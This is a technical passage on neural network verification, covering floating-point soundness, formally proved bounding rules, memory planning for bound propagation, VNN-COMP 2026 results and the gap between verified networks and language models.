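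A simple check for rounding errors is to repeat the proof in 64-bit arithmetic. In the auto_LiRPA scripts, calling `torch.set_default_dtype(torch.float64)` before creating the first tensor should be enough. If the lower bound barely changes and stays well above zero, rounding in the verifier probably didn't decide the result. If the bound drops from 0.0000004 to a negative number, the first proof was an artefact of rounding. This check doesn't catch formula errors, which give the same wrong answer in both precisions.

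Higher precision also brings the verifier's calculations closer to exact real-number arithmetic, but a deployed program computes a slightly different function. Its result depends on its precision and the order in which it adds numbers. That order can vary with the hardware, software library and batch size.

To test how much this difference can matter, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, modified an MNIST classifier so that a hidden part of it reacts to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The modified network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one setting and 0.11% in another. They then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 images and counted a set-up as sound only if it certified none of them.

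All ten set-ups, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and three versions of β-CROWN, failed when the hidden part reacted to precision. Three networks of increasing difficulty tested the set-ups on the order of additions. Every set-up passed on the easiest and failed on the hardest. On the middle one, the four ERAN analyses passed and the other six failed. Szász and colleagues attribute these four successes to luck, since they prove that neither method guarantees the right answer for every order. The hardest network is a stricter test than the others because it never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried.

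These networks were built to mislead verifiers. For a network from a trusted source, a reasonable precaution is to measure how far the deployed program's outputs differ from a 64-bit run on many inputs, and to accept only proofs whose margin is many times larger than that difference. This isn't a proof, and it doesn't help with a network from an untrusted source, whose maker can make the difference as large as they like. Szász and colleagues expect a guarantee to require a deployment that always adds in the same order, and a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding.

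### DeepZ's rounded arithmetic

DeepZ, described in a 2018 paper by Singh and colleagues, was an early attempt to include rounding in the bounds. It replaces every coefficient in a zonotope with a small interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after each operation, and adds a further error term because the order of floating-point additions affects their sum.

For a ReLU on [−2, 1], the slope λ = u/(u − l) is 1/3, which no binary floating-point number represents exactly. DeepZ stores the two neighbouring numbers on either side of it, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart in 64-bit arithmetic, and does the same for the constant. All later steps use these intervals, so the bounds include the accumulated rounding errors. Szász and colleagues prove that, for sums, such intervals always contain the exact result, whatever order the verifier adds the terms in.

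### Proving a bounding rule for every network

Sampling can miss unsound bounds, but a proof that the bounding rule is sound can rule them out. ConstraintFlow is a language for writing such rules for a single neuron, in a form close to how a paper would print them. All of DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. A companion tool, ProveSound, then tries to prove the rule sound.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes how ProveSound does this without being given a network. It builds a symbolic network that can stand for any concrete one up to a certain size. It then turns soundness into a question for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. For ReLU's upper line, the question is roughly:

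Are there numbers l < 0 < u and v in [l, u] such that max(0, v) > u(v − l)/(u − l)?

If the solver proves that no solution exists, the line is sound on every such interval. With the halved constant, l = −2, u = 2 and v = 2 would be a solution, which gives the programmer a case to debug.

The size limit applies to the number of neurons in the previous layer and to the number of symbolic variables, such as DeepZ's error terms. It matters mainly for affine layers and pooling, since an activation usually has one input neuron. In the tests in *ConstraintFlow* (2024), both limits were 2,048 for affine layers and 10 for max-pooling. A limit of 10 covers a 3 × 3 pooling window but not a 4 × 4 one.

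Those tests used existing rules with random bugs added, for example by swapping plus and minus, max and min, or a lower and an upper bound. The tool detected the error for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for simple operations. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses ProveSound to check automatically generated rules. When a rule fails, the solver's counterexamples help measure how far the rule is from being sound.

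Implementing a proved rule for whole layers can introduce new errors. For example, multiplying an n × n table by a list of n numbers can scale either its rows or its columns. If the table is all ones and the list is (1, 2), scaling the rows gives the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), while scaling the columns gives the row (1, 2) twice. PyTorch follows a fixed convention and reports no error if the programmer meant the other.

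In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present Neuton, a compiler that works out the right choice from the ConstraintFlow rule. They prove that the translation preserves the rule's meaning. They ran eight analyses, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP, on 32 networks at speeds comparable to those of hand-written libraries. Two of the eight had previously existed only as specifications.

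### Bound propagation inside a proof assistant

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network and the bounding method in Lean, a proof assistant. A Lean user writes a mathematical statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. TorchLean can model a network's arithmetic as exact or finite-precision, so users can specify which kind a theorem covers.

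It also checks CROWN-style certificates. This can save a lot of work, because finding good slopes takes many gradient steps, but checking a given set takes only one pass. A fast verifier outside Lean could search for the slopes, and its bugs would matter only if the checker accepted a false certificate.

TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* lists bounding rules for activations, arithmetic, batch normalisation, pooling and reshaping. Trigonometric functions need a separate import. According to TorchLean, some of its activation approximations aren't guaranteed bounds, so a user should check that a theorem covers each operator in the network.

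| Method | What the proof covers | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ's arithmetic | real-number results stay inside the computed intervals | the activation formulas, the C code, the processor's rounding; the order of additions in deployment |
| ConstraintFlow with ProveSound | a rule is sound for all networks within the size limits | the SMT solver, ProveSound's own code, any separate implementation of the rule |
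| Neuton | the generated layer code has the same meaning as the rule | the compiler's code, PyTorch, rounding |
| TorchLean | theorems stated and checked in Lean | Lean's kernel, the definitions in the theorem, the imported model, GPU code called from outside Lean |

Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each such method works only with a particular verifier. Requiring proofs is a longer-term goal for the organisers of VNN-COMP, and for now the competition relies mainly on counterexamples to expose false claims.

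## Planning time and memory for larger networks

Verification that takes seconds on a small network can take days or run out of GPU memory on a larger one. For bound propagation, time grows quickly with the network's depth and memory with the width of its layers.

### Counting layer steps

Because each hidden layer needs its own backward pass, a full CROWN run takes L(L + 1)/2 layer steps for L activation layers, which is 15 steps for 5 layers and 1,275 for 50. Kern and colleagues also give a running time that grows with the square of the depth. If a verifier has to split each activation into three nonlinear pieces, 50 layers can become 150, and the number of steps rises to 11,325.

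The steps for hidden bounds also take the most computation. If a hidden layer has 4,096 neurons, its coefficient matrix has 4,096 rows, so taking it back through one affine layer requires about as much arithmetic as running that layer on 4,096 inputs. The final pass for a ten-class property has only nine rows, so auto_LiRPA saves a lot of time by optimising only the last layer's bounds by default. On the 50-layer network, 20 gradient steps repeat 1,000 of these fast layer steps. Optimising the hidden bounds as well would repeat 25,500 layer steps, most of them slow.

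### Memory for one pair of layers

If two fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons each, bounding the later layer in terms of the earlier one requires a coefficient for every pair of neurons, or 16.8 million. In 32-bit arithmetic, these coefficients take 67 MB for the lower bounds and another 67 MB for the upper bounds.

Convolutional layers are often much wider. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons, so there are 4.3 billion pairs of neurons between two such layers. The coefficients take 17 GB for the lower bounds and another 17 GB for the upper bounds, while the weights of a 3 × 3 convolution between the layers take 0.15 MB. The compressed form that auto_LiRPA uses for convolutions saves memory because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. But the patch grows with every layer the pass goes through, and after about 16 such convolutions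 it covers the whole image.

Slope optimisation needs additional memory. When auto_LiRPA optimises hidden bounds, each bounded neuron by default has its own slopes for the earlier layers. For the two fully connected layers, this adds 16.8 million numbers. Adam, the default optimiser, keeps two running averages for each slope. Together with the slopes and their gradients, these take 268 MB. PyTorch must also keep intermediate results from the backward pass until it has computed the gradients.

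In branch and bound, every box in a batch has its own slopes, so memory use grows with batch size. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports measurements for an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights take about 1.5 MB. Peak memory was 212 MB with batches of 512 boxes and 1,537 MB with batches of 4,096. Each additional box therefore took about 0.37 MB, so a 24 GB GPU could hold about 65,000 boxes at once for this network.

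A user can make the same estimate before a long run by measuring two small batches. With `model`, `x0` and `box` from the first auto_LiRPA script, and the model and `x0` on the GPU:

```python
def peak_mb(n):
    torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()
    xs = BoundedTensor(x0.repeat(n, 1), box)
    model.compute_bounds(x=(xs,), method="CROWN-Optimized")
    return torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated() / 1e6

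per_box = (peak_mb(128) - peak_mb(64)) / 64
```

Repeating the proof in 64-bit arithmetic, as a check for rounding errors, roughly doubles the memory.

### Savings on a single GPU

| Saving | Cost |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds for the first affine layer | none if the input region is a box |
| Interval bounds for deeper layers | looser bounds, increasingly so with depth |
| No backward pass for stable ReLUs | none |
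| Bounding a layer's neurons in groups | more time |
| Smaller batches of boxes | more time |
| Slopes only for the final pass (default) | looser hidden bounds |
| `use_shared_alpha=True` | slightly looser bounds |

Interval bounds are exact for the first affine layer because the inputs in a box vary independently. A user can compute them with `IBP` and pass them in through `interm_bounds`. Using them for the first 25 of 50 layers saves only 300 of the 1,275 layer steps, since the passes for early layers are short, but it can save a lot of memory in a convolutional network, where the early layers are usually the widest.

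However, using intervals can loosen the bounds severely. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for some of the hidden layers of three MNIST networks, the output bounds moved by less than a millionth on the two-layer network, by up to 5.6 on the four-layer network and by up to 792 on the six-layer network, which is too loose to prove anything about the classifier's scores.

**Stable neurons.** A ReLU is stable if its pre-activation interval lies on one side of zero, and a tighter interval wouldn't improve its relaxation. If quick interval bounds show that 90% of a layer's neurons are stable, only the other 10% need rows in the coefficient matrix, and the 17 GB in the convolutional example shrink to 1.7 GB. This saving isn't available for smooth activations such as sigmoid, GELU or swish, because a narrower interval always improves their relaxation. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists no setting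 for skipping stable neurons, so a user who depends on this saving would need to check the installed version.

The rows of the coefficient matrix are independent, so a program can bound a layer one group of neurons at a time. With groups of 1,024, the 17 GB matrix becomes 64 matrices of 268 MB each, processed one after another. For output properties, the user can split the rows of `C` across several calls. For a hidden layer, the user can bound a shortened model that ends at that layer and pass the results to the full model through `interm_bounds`.

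With `use_shared_alpha`, all the neurons of a bounded layer use the same slopes for the layers before it. In the example with 4,096 neurons per layer, this reduces the number of slopes from 16.8 million to 4,096. *Bound Options* recommends this option for very large models.

Transformers multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the input, and the product of two 256 × 256 matrices contains 16.8 million elementary products. Setting the `matmul` option to `economic` computes interval bounds for the result without storing all of these products.

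### Splitting the work across GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to auto_LiRPA and tested them on two GPUs.

*Tensor parallelism* splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices. Each GPU handles half the neurons of a layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results after every second layer. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. The hidden bounds inside a split section would need extra communication between the GPUs, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use intervals there instead. These intervals caused the deviations of up to 792 in the six-layer network. The bounds remained sound, but the method is practical only for shallow networks.

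*Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the stored weights across the GPUs. Before each step, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the full weight matrix, which they delete after the step. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

| Network | Stored before the run | Peak during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 2,272 → 417 MB | 3,800 → 2,527 MB |
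| 4 layers of 8,192 | 8,760 → 1,594 MB | 14,759 → 9,782 MB |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 9,721 → 930 MB | 16,726 → 10,232 MB |

These savings are too large to come from splitting the weights alone. The network in the first row has less than 0.3 GB of weights, so moving half of them to another GPU saves at most 0.15 GB, yet peak memory fell by 1.3 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to other buffers that the single-GPU run allocates and the sharded run partly avoids. Freeing those buffers might therefore achieve some of the saving on one GPU.

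Adding more GPUs would bring diminishing memory savings. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate a peak of h²(d/P + 1 + C) numbers in memory for d layers of width h on P GPUs, where C is the number of coefficient matrices held at a time. Their estimate for one GPU is h²(d + C). With d = 4 and C = 2, the peak falls from 6h² on one GPU to 5h² on two and 4h² on four, but it stays above 3h² however many are added.

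With slope optimisation, splitting the weights across GPUs saved almost no memory. On a large CIFAR-100 residual network from the competition, the single-GPU and sharded runs both proved the property with α-CROWN alone, before any branching. Peak memory was 4,611 MB on one GPU and 4,642 MB on each of two. The slopes took more than 4 GB of this and the weights about 95 MB. The competition's figure of at most 3.8 million parameters would put the weights even lower, at about 15 MB. In the branch-and-bound test on the MNIST network, sharding added 4 MB per GPU.

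Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes are now the bottleneck and that the next step is to split them across GPUs. Until someone does this, a user with several GPUs can, without new code, cut the input region into parts and verify each on a different GPU.

Memory comparisons are only fair if both runs do the same work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin noticed that the single-GPU run in early tests was enlarging its batches automatically, which made sharding appear to have a 27-fold advantage.

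### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 tools on 24 regular benchmark sets and six extended ones. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets and nine extended ones. In 2026, the tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and most used a machine with a 24 GB A10G GPU. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN proved or found a counterexample to 94% of the 3,373 regular properties.

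The table shows a selection from the regular track. Where the report gives no limit per property, the time shown is an average calculated from the total for the set.

| Benchmark set | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 13 |
| Power grid, with sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 98.6% | 8 |
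| Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80% | 9 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% | 8 |
| Image generators, five inputs | 0.5–68 million | 1,029 s | 95.2% | 9 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 80% | 3 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 100% | 4 |

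The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the Transformers, but some of its properties change only one pixel of the image. The image generators have only five inputs, so splitting the input region works well. The Transformers are small, but all 3,072 input values can change, and attention contains products and softmax. The benchmark proposers removed every Transformer property that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, and filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets similarly. A random sample of images would give a higher share of verified properties.

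Several sets were too hard for most tools. Only three tools solved any traffic-sign properties, all by finding counterexamples. In a set on the stability of a drone controller, four tools found counterexamples, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second overall, proved any properties. In the extended track, only these two solved any property of a network with several kinds of input.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 Transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs independent confirmation because ACT had ten wrong or unconfirmed results on other sets. The Transformer set is also unlikely to expose false proofs, since almost none of its properties have known counterexamples.

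SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows roughly what auto_LiRPA can do without branch and bound. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and ran on a machine without a GPU. It solved 46% of the regular properties, but most of these were counterexamples, and it reported only 544 proofs compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The basic method is sometimes enough, though. It solved 149 of 150 properties on a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

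The most useful figures for planning a run on a whole test set come from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On one CIFAR-10 network, 6.6% of the images timed out. A wider version classified more images correctly (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but 14.3% timed out and the certified share fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Those 1,433 timeouts alone would take more than 16 days if run one after another on one machine, or less than two days with a limit of 100 seconds.

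### The distance to language models

The Transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. The developers of the strongest current models rarely publish sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 13 million times as many as the largest Transformer in the competition.

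A verifier would run out of memory long before reaching the size of GPT-2. Each of GPT-2's 12 blocks has a GELU layer with 3,072 neurons per token, and the model reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each of these layers has up to 3.1 million neurons. At that length, the full coefficient matrix between two such layers would take 40 TB for each of the lower and upper bounds. With eight tokens, each matrix would take 2.4 GB, which fits on a GPU, but the bounds would still have to stay tight through 12 blocks of attention.

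*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks of whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under small perturbations, with 50 inputs at each of three perturbation sizes. The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, no false result appeared in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. At a perturbation size of 0.002, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 lowered the share of successful checks from 54% to 40%. Finding no false results in tests does not prove that a multiplier is sound, so these results are weaker than those of the verifiers described here.

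Verifiers can already handle a small network that works on a language model's output. In the competition's safeNLP set, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters predicts, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each property covers a box around several paraphrases of one sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 properties within the 20-second limit for each, and proved 418 of them true. These proofs cover only the classifier, so the language model could still turn a new paraphrase into numbers outside the box.
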